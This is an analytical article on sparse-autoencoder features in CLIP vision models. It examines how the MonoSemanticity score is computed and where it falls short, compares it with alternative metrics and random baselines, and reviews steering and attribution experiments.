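A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few dictionary features from a long list. Each feature has a fixed direction in activation space. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Mateusz Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP ViT-L/14. They ran ImageNet's training photographs through the model and recorded the class token's vector, from which CLIP computes its output. They recorded it in the residual stream after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, where it has 1,024 coordinates, and after CLIP's final projection, where it has 768.

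Training repeats four steps:

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the vector v and multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives one number for each feature.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these numbers to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation fⱼ by its feature's direction nⱼ and adds up the results to rebuild the vector: v̂ = Σⱼ fⱼnⱼ + b.
4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between v and v̂.

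The simplest sparsity rule is a ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the activations. Pach and colleagues instead used BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch of pictures, so that an average of K features stay active per picture. They usually set K to 20. For a batch of 4,096 pictures, this keeps 81,920 activations, and a complicated picture can have more than 20 if simpler ones have fewer.

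The expansion factor, which is the number of features divided by the number of coordinates, ranged from 1 to 64, so the largest dictionary for the output vector had 49,152 features. The SAE is not given any concepts to look for. It is used in the hope that CLIP stores many concepts in overlapping directions but uses only a few for any one picture. Giving each concept its own feature would then be an efficient way to rebuild the vectors.

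The team also trained a Matryoshka variant, named after the nested Russian dolls. It rebuilds each vector four times, using the first 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the features. With 768 features, that means the first 48, 144, 336 and 768. Training minimises the sum of the four errors, so the first 48 features have to be useful without the others. This favours general concepts early in the list and more specific ones later.

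### How the score works

MS is the average similarity of pairs of pictures, weighted by how strongly both pictures activate the unit. To calculate it, one first rescales the unit's activations so that the lowest in the collection becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If ãₙ is the rescaled activation for picture n, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of pictures n and m according to a separate image encoder, then

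MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

where both sums cover every pair of different pictures. Pach and colleagues mainly used DINOv2, a network trained without captions, to measure similarity.

Suppose a collection has two koala images with activations of 1 and a bus image with an activation of 0.1. The koalas have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the bus. The koala pair has a weight of 1 and each koala–bus pair 0.1, so the score is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. If the bus had an activation of 0, the score would be 0.8.

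The paper's first version printed a different formula, which divided by N(N − 1), twice the number of pairs, instead of by the summed weights. The team can't have calculated its results this way, because a feature that fired at full strength for 50 of 50,000 pictures would score at most 0.000001, but that version reported scores up to 1.00. The version published at the NeurIPS conference divides by the summed weights, as does *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) when it restates the original method.

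Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also found a much faster way to calculate the score. Let hₙ be the encoder's vector for picture n, scaled to length 1, and let W be the sum of ãₙhₙ over all pictures. Squaring the length of W gives every pair's ãₙãₘsₙₘ twice, plus ãₙ² for each picture paired with itself. Therefore

MS = (|W|² − Σãₙ²) / ((Σãₙ)² − Σãₙ²)

This requires one pass through the pictures instead of comparing every pair, which cuts the time for 50,000 pictures from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds.

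The faster formula also makes the score easier to understand. When many pictures activate a unit, the sums of ãₙ² are relatively small, so the score is roughly the squared length of the weighted average of the picture vectors. This average has a length of 1 if the vectors all point the same way, and is much shorter if they point in many directions and mostly cancel out.

### Scores for CLIP's units and features

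Here are the scores for the Matryoshka dictionaries, with DINOv2 measuring similarity.

| Where the vector came from | Best original unit | Best feature, equal width | Best feature, 64 times as wide | Average feature, equal width | Average feature, 4 times as wide | Average feature, 64 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Layer 17 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
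| Layer 22 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Layer 23 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Output vector | 0.01 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries had lower best scores at equal width, between 0.57 and 0.73, but still far above 0.01, so the advantage doesn't come only from having more units. For the output vector, about 90% of the Matryoshka features scored higher than the original units even with only 768 of each.

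The best scores overstate how monosemantic a typical dictionary feature is. In layer 11, the widest dictionary's 65,536 features scored 0.03 on average, though the best scored 1.00. The highest-scoring features respond to things like close-ups of koalas, while a typical feature responds to a much more varied set of pictures.

Some of the perfect scores may also come from features that fire for very few pictures. About 20 of the 49,152 features are active per picture, so each feature fires for an average of about 20 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, and some may fire for just two. The score of a feature that fires for two pictures is the similarity between them, which would be close to 1 for nearly identical photographs. The worst features in the widest dictionaries scored between −0.10 and −0.14, which is also what one would expect if they fired for only two or three unrelated pictures.

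In most layers, average scores rose as dictionaries widened to about fourfold width, then fell in the widest ones. A wider dictionary still contains more high-scoring features because it has so many more features. Someone looking for a clean detector of a particular thing may therefore prefer a wide dictionary, even though a random feature from it is less likely to be clean.

In SigLIP, AIMv2 and WebSSL, the best original unit in the last layer also scored 0.01, and the best feature at equal width scored between 0.59 and 0.83. Four networks with different training are unlikely to all have equally bad units, so the 0.01 is probably due more to the score than to the networks.

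### The cost in reconstruction

Researchers use R² to measure how well an SAE reconstructs the activations. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* calculates it by dividing the squared error by the squared distance of the activations from their average, then subtracting the result from 1. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that does no better than replacing every vector with the average scores 0.

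Allowing fewer active features raises the scores but makes the reconstruction worse. Pach and colleagues showed this with Matryoshka dictionaries for CLIP's output vector:

| Active features per picture (K) | R² | Average MS | Best MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

(The paper's caption says these dictionaries are 16 times as wide as the output vector. The results for K = 20 match those for equal width, though, so the caption is probably wrong.)

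When K is 1, the SAE does little more than sort pictures into groups, because each picture activates about one feature. With 768 features and 50,000 pictures, a group has 65 pictures on average, close to the 50 in each ImageNet category. The features could therefore score well by roughly matching those categories, without revealing much about how CLIP combines concepts in a picture.

Even at K = 20, the reconstruction misses a third of the variance. Widening the dictionary to 49,152 features raised R² only to 78.2%. The missing part might be noise, but might also include concepts that the dictionary has no feature for. A high average score shows that the SAE's features respond to similar pictures, not that CLIP's activations consist entirely of such features.

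Matryoshka dictionaries' better scores also come with some loss of accuracy. At equal width, their R² for the output vector was 66.8%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary BatchTopK.

### Why the original units all score 0.01

A unit can score 0.01 even if its strongest activations all come from one concept. Suppose the 1% of pictures that activate a unit most strongly all show koalas. These pictures have a weight of 1 and a similarity of 0.8 to each other. The other 99% have a weight of 0.5, and all remaining pairs of pictures have a similarity of 0.01.

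The average weight is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, so pairs of koalas make up only 0.01²/0.505², or about 0.04%, of the total weight. The score is 0.01 + 0.0004 × 0.79, which still rounds to 0.01, even though this coordinate's top 500 pictures in a collection of 50,000 would all be of koalas.

Even a weak background lowers the score a lot, because it covers the other 99% of pictures. If those pictures had a weight of 0.05, the score would be only 0.03. At a weight of 0.01 it would be 0.21, and at 0 it would be 0.8. An SAE's sparsity rule sets most activations to exactly zero, so its features avoid this problem almost automatically.

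Rescaling can make a coordinate look active when it isn't, which weakens one possible defense of the low score, that a unit active for every picture isn't monosemantic over its whole range. If a coordinate ranges from −6 to 6, rescaling turns −6 into 0 and 6 into 1, so a picture with an activation of zero gets a weight of 0.5. The coordinate adds nothing to the vector for that picture, yet the score counts it as half active. A feature's lowest activation is normally zero already, so rescaling leaves its inactive pictures at zero.

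The published scores suggest that this affects all of CLIP's coordinates. They averaged 0.0135 in every layer, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP instead of DINOv2, the same coordinates averaged about 0.48. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline similarity of 0.485 for ImageNet pictures, also measured with CLIP. The coordinates' scores are therefore about the same as the average similarity of all the pictures, ignoring activations.

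This also explains why SAE features easily outscore the original units. A feature counts toward the 90% if the pictures that activate it are slightly more alike than random ImageNet pictures. A fairer test would set each coordinate's weaker activations to zero before scoring it. The test could keep the strongest 2.6%, because a feature in a dictionary with 768 features and K = 20 fires for about that share of pictures on average. Any advantage the SAE features still had would have to come from the directions the SAE found rather than from setting weak activations to zero.

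ResNet channels would probably score higher than residual-stream coordinates even without this adjustment, because a ReLU already sets their negative activations to zero. How much higher depends on how often a channel is weakly active. The researchers didn't score such channels, so the figure of 0.01 is not evidence about the multimodal neurons from 2021.

### Do people agree with the score?

Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgments in a study of 71 people recruited online. Each of the 1,000 questions showed two sets of pictures, one for each of two units, containing the 16 ImageNet pictures that most strongly activated that unit. Participants chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority decided. The units came from the last layer of CLIP and from three SAEs, one of them trained on SigLIP.

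The majority chose the higher-scoring unit 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper's first version gave 79.0%.) Agreement rose from 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. So the score is good at distinguishing a koala detector from a unit that responds to unrelated images, but small differences don't mean much. The average scores of most of these dictionaries differ by less than 0.1, so ranking the dictionaries by average score isn't very informative.

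The study also tests only part of what the score measures. MS uses every picture, weighted by activation, but participants saw only the 16 with the highest activations. A coordinate that responded most strongly to koalas and half as strongly to everything else would look excellent to them despite its score of 0.01. The paper reports agreement rates by difference in score, so they don't show how often people liked a coordinate better than its score would suggest. Other researchers could check this using the accompanying benchmark, which records the units, scores and answers for every question.

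### One concept in several forms

A multimodal neuron responds to pictures that look very different, which can lower its MS. Suppose a unit responds equally to three facets of one concept: photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of his written name. Two pictures have a similarity of 0.7 if they come from the same facet and 0.05 if they don't. These invented numbers are plausible for an encoder whose similarities depend mainly on appearance.

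With many pictures of each facet, a third of the pairs come from the same facet, so the score is 0.7/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.27. Now suppose another unit responds equally to photographs of koalas and photographs of buses, with the same similarities within and between groups. Half of its pairs come from the same group, so it scores 0.7/2 + 0.05/2 = 0.38. The polysemantic unit scores higher than the monosemantic one because it responds to fewer visually distinct groups.

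Using CLIP to measure similarity might reduce the problem, but, as with automatic labels, it could also hide mixtures of concepts that CLIP itself confuses, such as actors and velociraptors.

The penalty for multimodal units probably had little effect on the published scores, because ImageNet contains few rendered words or public figures. For the same reason, the scores can't show whether dictionary features are multimodal like the Spider-Man neuron. The SAEs were also trained on ImageNet, so they were unlikely to learn features for celebrities or written names.

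"Multimodal" can also mean that a feature fires for both images and captions. According to Qin and colleagues, earlier researchers who trained SAEs on CLIP's shared space of image and text vectors found that most features fired only for images or only for captions. The image-only features could still be multimodal in the sense that Goh and colleagues used, because a picture of the word "spider" is an image.

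The score also favours narrow concepts over broad ones. A detector for all birds will normally score lower than a detector for owls, although both respond to one concept. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on pictures of living things, with five levels sized to match those of the species tree from kingdom to family. They measured how specific each feature was by pairing the 16 pictures that activated it most strongly and finding the depth of each pair's lowest common ancestor in the tree. The average depth rose from 3.33 for the three features in the first level to 4.06 for those in the last, although it dipped to 2.92 in the second. The average MS rose from 0.06 to 0.24.

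### The effect of the scoring encoder

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, show how much the score depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. They found that the average cosine similarity between pictures from a 100-category version of ImageNet was 0.52 with CLIP ViT-B/32, 0.33 with BLIP2 (another vision-language model), and 0.07 with DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2). CLIP's vectors cluster around a common direction, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated pictures have fairly similar vectors.

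Using CLIP as the encoder raises the scores of all units, whatever they respond to. A unit with completely random activations would score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. When Filus and Pokuciński scored SAE features with different encoders, CLIP gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest. Comparing a CLIP-based score from one paper with a DINO-based score from another would therefore be meaningless.

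Comparisons between scores from the same encoder are more reliable. For the fourfold Matryoshka dictionary on CLIP's output vector, the features scored an average of 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP, while the original units scored 0.0135 and 0.48. The features therefore covered roughly similar shares of the distance from the original units' score to a perfect score, 22% with DINOv2 and 27% with CLIP.

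The human study also supports this. With pairs grouped by their DINOv2 scores, people agreed with the CLIP-based ranking about as often as with the DINOv2-based one at nearly every level of difference. Anisotropy changes the size of the scores a lot but seems to have much less effect on which of two units scores higher.

### Comparing sets of active features

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), an alternative that needs no outside encoder. It describes each picture by its set of active SAE features, where a feature is active if its activation exceeds its average on the training data. The similarity of two pictures is the number of features active for both divided by the number active for either. A feature's TMS is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of pictures that activate it.

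Suppose one picture of a bird activates the features for wings, beak, feathers and sky, and another activates those for wings, beak, feathers and grass. The pictures share three of the five features active in either, so their similarity is 0.6. If the supposed wing feature also fires for a picture of a car, along with three other features, the car picture shares only one of seven features with the first bird picture, for a similarity of 0.14. A feature that mixes birds and cars will score lower than one that fires only for birds.

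Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of three networks, varying K, the width and the sparsity rule. For DINOv3, TMS and MS ranked features similarly, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. CLIP's SAEs had the highest average MS in every configuration when each network was used to score its own SAEs. They also came first on TMS in 13 of the 18 configurations, though by smaller margins. CLIP's strong results may therefore not be due entirely to anisotropy.

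To test whether the scores predict anything useful, they trained a simple classifier on each SAE's features, deleted the features that mattered most for a class, and measured how much accuracy fell for that class. If one feature represents the whole class, deleting it should reduce accuracy a lot. Across CLIP's 18 SAEs, the drop in accuracy from deleting four features correlated with average TMS at 0.86 and with average MS at 0.65. For DINOv3, the correlations were 0.88 for TMS and 0.89 for MS. When they deleted 16 or more features from CLIP's SAEs, neither score had a statistically significant correlation with the drop.

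These correlations could come partly from sparsity. When only ten features are active per picture, deleting one removes more of the picture's description than when 64 are active, whether or not the feature is monosemantic. A small K also raises TMS automatically. Any two pictures that activate a feature share at least that feature, so their similarity is at least 1/19 (0.053) with ten active features each, and at least 1/127 (0.008) with 64. The difference is large compared with the average TMS of 0.084 that the researchers report for one of their SAEs.

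TMS also can't show whether features are cleaner than the original units, and Filus and Pokuciński applied it only to features. If coordinates were treated the same way, roughly half would be above their average for any picture. Two random halves share a quarter of all coordinates and together cover three quarters, which gives a similarity of 0.33. Meaningless coordinates would therefore score well above an SAE that averages 0.084. TMS would strongly favor units that are active for every picture, whereas MS puts them at a disadvantage.

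TMS does not solve the problem of a concept appearing in several visual forms either. A photograph of a spider may activate features for legs and webs, while an image of the written word may activate features for lettering. The two images would share few features besides the one for spiders, so a multimodal feature would again score lower than one that responds only to photographs.

### Features at weaker activations

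Like a neuron, an SAE feature can look monosemantic when it fires strongly but respond to a mix of concepts when it fires weakly. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP ViT-L/14 and looked at pictures from the top, middle and bottom of each feature's active range. One feature's strongest pictures showed polar bears and ice, but its weaker ones included sports and food. Another's strongest pictures showed surgeons and operating rooms, while its weaker ones included shoes, X-rays and soccer. Both features ranked in the top 450 by MS, so a high MS rank doesn't guarantee that a feature is monosemantic across its active range.

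They also measured class purity, the share of a feature's active pictures that belong to its most common ImageNet class. It averaged 0.144, or 0.217 when stronger activations counted for more. Purity has a low ceiling for features that fire often, so these averages are less bad than they look. If 64 of 8,192 features are active for an average picture, the average feature fires for about 390 of 50,000 pictures. With 50 pictures per class, such a feature can't have a purity above 0.13. A perfect detector for dogs would score even lower, because ImageNet divides dogs into more than 100 breeds.

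Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues then added MS to the SAE's training objective to favor features that fire for similar pictures. Average purity rose to 0.462, and average MS on ImageNet rose from 0.437 to 0.602, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The polar-bear feature now responded mostly to bears throughout its range. But this objective also discourages features that respond to one concept in several forms, so it might make an SAE worse at finding the multimodal units CLIP is known for.

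Qin and colleagues used a stricter measure that counts every activation above a tiny threshold equally. When they used CLIP to measure similarity, two publicly available SAEs for CLIP scored 0.519 and 0.521 on ImageNet, barely above the baseline of 0.485. These SAEs are much less sparse than those of Pach and colleagues. One averaged 916 active features per picture, and the other more than 10,000. Using an SAE therefore doesn't ensure monosemantic features, and the scores depend heavily on how sparse the SAE is and how much weight the measure gives to weak activations.

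The same researchers also trained a version of CLIP whose own output units are sparse. They added a ReLU to the output and widened it from 768 to 55,296 units, which gives the units a privileged basis. On ImageNet, the sparser of their two models scored 0.559 on this measure, higher than both SAEs and the baseline of 0.485. Its average accuracy on six zero-shot classification tests equalled that of an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison. The improvement over the baseline is modest, but it suggests that CLIP's output units are mixed partly because ordinary training doesn't encourage each unit to represent a single concept.

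### Clean responses and clean effects

MS measures only what activates a unit, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the unit's effect on the output is equally specific. Pach and colleagues tested this by changing features inside LLaVA, a chat model that receives images through CLIP. A feature for golden retrievers could make the model talk about dogs of any kind. Pach and colleagues suggest that this may be because the language model distinguishes breeds less finely than the SAE does, not because the feature itself is imprecise.

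Across 100 features and ten prompts, raising a feature made its concept appear in 48.7% of LLaVA's answers. In 42.4%, the concept appeared and the answer still followed the prompt. A standard alternative, which adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept, achieved both in 35.8% of answers. Features therefore have useful effects, but this experiment didn't compare them with single coordinates.

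Joseph and colleagues made that comparison on the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32 and found a much smaller difference than MS suggests. In the deeper layers, about 10 to 15% of units could push CLIP's output strongly towards one or a few words (1,322 of 12,000 features in one sample). The share was similar for features and coordinates, even though nearly all features score higher than the coordinates on MS.

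## Do the dictionary features pass independent tests?

Dictionary features pass some independent tests. In CLIP, trained features match human-labelled concepts in pictures much better than untrained ones do, and their responses tend to change in the right direction when an editing program adds or removes the concept. Changing a single feature also affects how a chat model describes a picture. But most of these tests leave out CLIP's original neurons, so they don't show that the features are more monosemantic than the neurons. The tests also weaken the evidence from the MonoSemanticity score, which barely distinguishes trained dictionaries from untrained ones.

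### Why compare with a random dictionary?

A direction can have coherent top images even if it doesn't represent anything in CLIP, because CLIP gives similar pictures similar vectors. Two close-ups of koalas, for example, have nearly the same value along any direction, including a random one. If one koala ranks at the top of a random direction, other koalas will probably rank near it. An untrained dictionary shows how much coherence arises this way. If a trained one does no better, its coherent images are weak evidence that training found the concepts CLIP uses.

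Three studies from 2026 test features more strictly than by looking at their top images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with human labels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the researchers fixed parts of a dictionary at random values and measured how much worse it became. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had a language model describe each feature and predict where it would fire. Only the first study measured CLIP's features numerically:

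| Study | Networks | Random or untrained dictionary? | Original units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and colleagues | CLIP and DINOv2 | Yes | No |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Two language models; CLIP by eye only | Yes | No |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer | No | For DINOv2 only |

Klotz and colleagues scored trained dictionaries, an untrained dictionary and purely random activations, and the average MonoSemanticity score differed little between the three. This is less surprising for their bird photographs, which all look fairly similar, but it also happened with varied everyday scenes. A higher average is therefore poor evidence that training has found real concepts. The best scores may still be informative, since the score was designed for single features.

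Korznikov and colleagues used three partly random baselines. One fixes each feature's direction at random, and another fixes what activates it, apart from a threshold. The third, called soft-frozen, lets each feature's direction change but keeps its cosine similarity to the random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The table shows their results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a labelled concept, and editing measures whether changing features alters one fact without altering others.

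| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model write a description of each feature and use it to predict which passages activate the feature. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained dictionary and 88% accurate for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that passing the standard tests doesn't show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

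The soft-frozen baseline is much less random than it sounds, though. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and f a concept's direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the rule, and its cosine similarity with f is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with f, so this feature has learned a lot about the concept. Training can also freely change what activates the feature. The more tightly constrained baselines did clearly worse on some tests. For example, when the activation patterns were random, only about 30% of features had descriptions that predicted activations with more than 70% accuracy.

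For CLIP, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random dictionaries only by looking at pictures. They used existing SAEs for four layers of ViT-B/32 and chose features that fire rarely. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer than random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison used no scores or blinded judges, so it adds little to the results of Klotz and colleagues.

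### Do features match concepts that people label?

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on the class-token vectors of CLIP ViT-L/14, using two labelled image collections. CUB contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast. COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. The researchers treated each feature as on or off and looked for the features that best matched each label.

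The researchers measured how well each feature matched a concept using the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). Suppose 100 pictures show a striped breast, and feature A fires for 60 of them and nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6, so its F1 is 0.75. If feature B fires for only the other 40, its F1 is 0.57. Counting a picture as detected when either feature fires gives an F1 of 1. This is an example of feature splitting, where each feature responds only to the concept but no single feature represents all of it.

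Because a concept may be split across several features, Klotz and colleagues matched each label with up to three. Their program picks the best feature, removes the pictures it accounts for, and looks for another that matches the rest. Groups of features consistently matched the labels better than single features did. When the program could use up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five, and a few needed more than ten.

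Some of these groups may contain more general features rather than fragments. "Yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" could share a feature for yellow, which would be monosemantic even though it matches three labels. In one example, features matched with orange upperparts also fired for birds with orange underparts, so they apparently don't distinguish between the body parts named in the labels.

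A feature can also match a label because of something that often appears alongside the concept. The feature that best matched "sports ball" in one dictionary had four tennis pictures as its strongest examples, one of which showed no ball. To separate the concept from its surroundings, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing in a picture, producing 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute and 2,534 pairs of scenes with and without an object.

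The researchers counted how often the matched features switched on when the program added a concept and off when it removed one. If the features switch on in 70% of additions and off in 50% of removals, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Trained dictionaries scored clearly above zero, while untrained dictionaries and random activations scored near zero. This is the best evidence here that CLIP's dictionary features track real concepts. However, features matched to a label that should have stayed the same still changed in about 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. Faulty edits could explain some of these changes, since the researchers estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs they didn't check by hand are wrong.

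Larger dictionaries often did worse on this test. On COCO, they matched the labels better, but for three of the four SAE types their responses to edits got worse beyond a certain size. The best sizes were mostly between 512 and 2,048 features, far smaller than the dictionaries of 49,152 or more features whose best features got perfect MonoSemanticity scores. However, the researchers trained the dictionaries on fairly small image collections, and some of the larger bird dictionaries showed signs of overfitting, so the best size may be larger with more data.

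Every dictionary also matched the labels much less well than a linear probe on CLIP's original vector did. The information is present in CLIP, but the dictionaries don't fully separate it into individual features. The probe combines all the coordinates, so this result doesn't show how well any single coordinate would match the labels.

### Can a language model predict where a feature fires?

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from language models, the autointerpretability score (AIS). It has four steps:

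1. LLaVA describes each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over a picture.
2. Another language model, Gemma, receives the descriptions and the feature's activations for five strongly activating pictures, and proposes what the feature detects.
3. Gemma uses this explanation to predict the activation in every cell of ten more pictures, half of them strongly activating and half random.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

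The test covered 27 combinations of network, image collection and SAE type. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 overall, and from 0.06 to 0.35 for SigLIP, the network most similar to CLIP. Shuffling the descriptions brought the score down to about zero, so the scores reflect more than chance. But a low score doesn't prove that a feature is polysemantic, since the descriptions may leave out the visual detail the feature responds to.

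The researchers also checked the method against scores from 16 people, using two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 pictures, the people's scores and the language model's scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anything from weak to strong.

Their main conclusion is that common measures of feature quality don't agree with each other or with AIS. The averages over the nine combinations for each SAE type show a striking mismatch:

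| SAE type | Features active per patch | AIS | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The formula they used for the MonoSemanticity score may explain much of this. It has the same error as the formula Pach and colleagues first printed, so a feature that fires rarely gets a low score even if its pictures are very similar. In the table, the score falls as features become sparser. We can't tell from these results whether the corrected score would agree with AIS.

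The study compared features with the original coordinates only for DINOv2 on bird pictures. In the final layer, features had an average AIS of 0.35 and coordinates 0.28. In an early layer, both scored 0.30, but the researchers had to drop 181 coordinates whose predicted and actual activations were all zero, leaving at most 19. The comparison also used an ordinary ReLU dictionary, with about half its features active on each patch, so it only weakly supports the idea that *sparse* features are easier to explain than coordinates.

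Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, made a more relevant comparison using CLIP's output vectors. They took the 20 images and 20 texts that most strongly activated each unit and measured how much more alike these were than random ones. SAE features scored higher than the original coordinates for both images and texts. The test ignores weaker activations, so it avoids the main reason coordinates do so badly on the MonoSemanticity score. But they didn't test an untrained dictionary, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from training.

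### Changing what LLaVA reports

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tests whether the features in a CLIP dictionary affect a model's behaviour or only sort pictures. The researchers placed the dictionary between LLaVA's image encoder and its language model. They then set one feature to a chosen value on every image patch and rebuilt the patch vectors from the dictionary, leaving the language model unchanged.

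When LLaVA was given a blank white image and asked for a love poem, raising a pencil feature gradually turned the poem into one about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. Lowering a knife feature made LLaVA first describe knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then stop mentioning them, although it still listed the strawberries.

They also asked LLaVA to name what it saw in exactly one word and compared that word with the 16 pictures that most strongly activate the feature. The similarities below come from CLIP:

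| Picture given to LLaVA | Feature unchanged | Feature raised |
|---|---|---|
| Blank white image | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.211 | 0.263 |

The increase looks small because the possible range is narrow. ImageNet pictures have an average similarity of 0.185 with a random class name and 0.283 with the right one. Raising a feature moved the answers from about 27% to about 77% of the way between those two averages. The blank-image test covered the first 1,000 features, so the effect isn't limited to a few striking examples.

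This experiment has no control with random directions or original coordinates. Adding a direction to every patch moves CLIP's vectors towards those of pictures with high readings along it. If koalas happen to rank highest along a random direction, adding that direction might also make LLaVA mention koalas. Steering therefore shows that a feature's direction carries usable information, but not that CLIP uses that direction as a unit. When Joseph and colleagues steered CLIP's own output, single coordinates worked about as often as features.

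### What makes a feature fire?

People often interpret a feature by looking at the patches where it fires most strongly. This can be misleading, because attention copies information between patches. By the later layers, a background patch may contain information about an object elsewhere in the picture.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced feature activations in CLIP ViT-L/14 back to the parts of the picture that produced them. Their attribution method starts from a feature's activation and works backwards through the network, dividing the credit among the inputs at each step. One feature, which they called "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of floor, but the method traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

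To check the attributions, they added patches of the original image to a blank one, starting with the patches that had the highest attribution. The feature's activation recovered faster than when they started with the patches where it had fired most strongly. A feature therefore often fires on patches other than the ones that cause it to fire.

According to Han and colleagues, the "Despair" feature needs both spilled pills and a frowning face, whereas a polysemantic unit responds to *either* of two unrelated things. A feature that requires both could represent a single, more specific idea. A label based on the feature's strongest patch would miss both parts.

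They inspected the first 100 features in each layer and found that such mismatches were rare in early layers but affected about 14% of those in layer 22. This share may not be typical of the whole dictionary, because they used Matryoshka SAEs, whose training encourages the first features to be the most general. They also judged the mismatches by eye.

### Local and image-wide features

*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, April 2026) examines the distinction between local and image-wide features. A feature labelled "dog" might respond to a patch of fur or combine evidence from the whole picture. Ro, Choi and Kim call this difference a feature's information scope.

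To measure it, they cut two overlapping crops from a picture, one patch apart diagonally. The overlap has the same pixels in both crops, but its position and surroundings differ slightly. They then compared where a feature fires within the overlap, using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the activation must move to turn one map into the other. The Contextual Dependency Score is this distance divided by the overlap's diagonal, averaged over five pictures that strongly activate the feature.

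In CLIP ViT-B/16, the overlap is 13 × 13 patches, with a diagonal of about 18.4 patches. If a feature's activation moves by three patches, it scores 3/18.4, or about 0.16. The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.14 for this model, so the feature narrowly counts as image-wide. A feature that stays on the same piece of fur scores 0 and counts as local.

They trained SAEs on patches from the last layer of three CLIP models. The second column shows that most features were local. The other columns give the accuracy of a simple ImageNet classifier after they subtracted one feature group's contribution from CLIP's patch vectors.

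| CLIP model | Image-wide features | Nothing removed | Local removed | Image-wide removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 29% | 74.8% | 64.9% | 75.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 15% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 32% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% |

Removing local features cut the score for labelling each part of a scene by roughly 40 to 55%, while removing image-wide features changed it by less than one point. The local group has more features, which could explain some of this difference. In the model with the largest input images, removing *either* group improved classification, so image-wide features aren't just noise.

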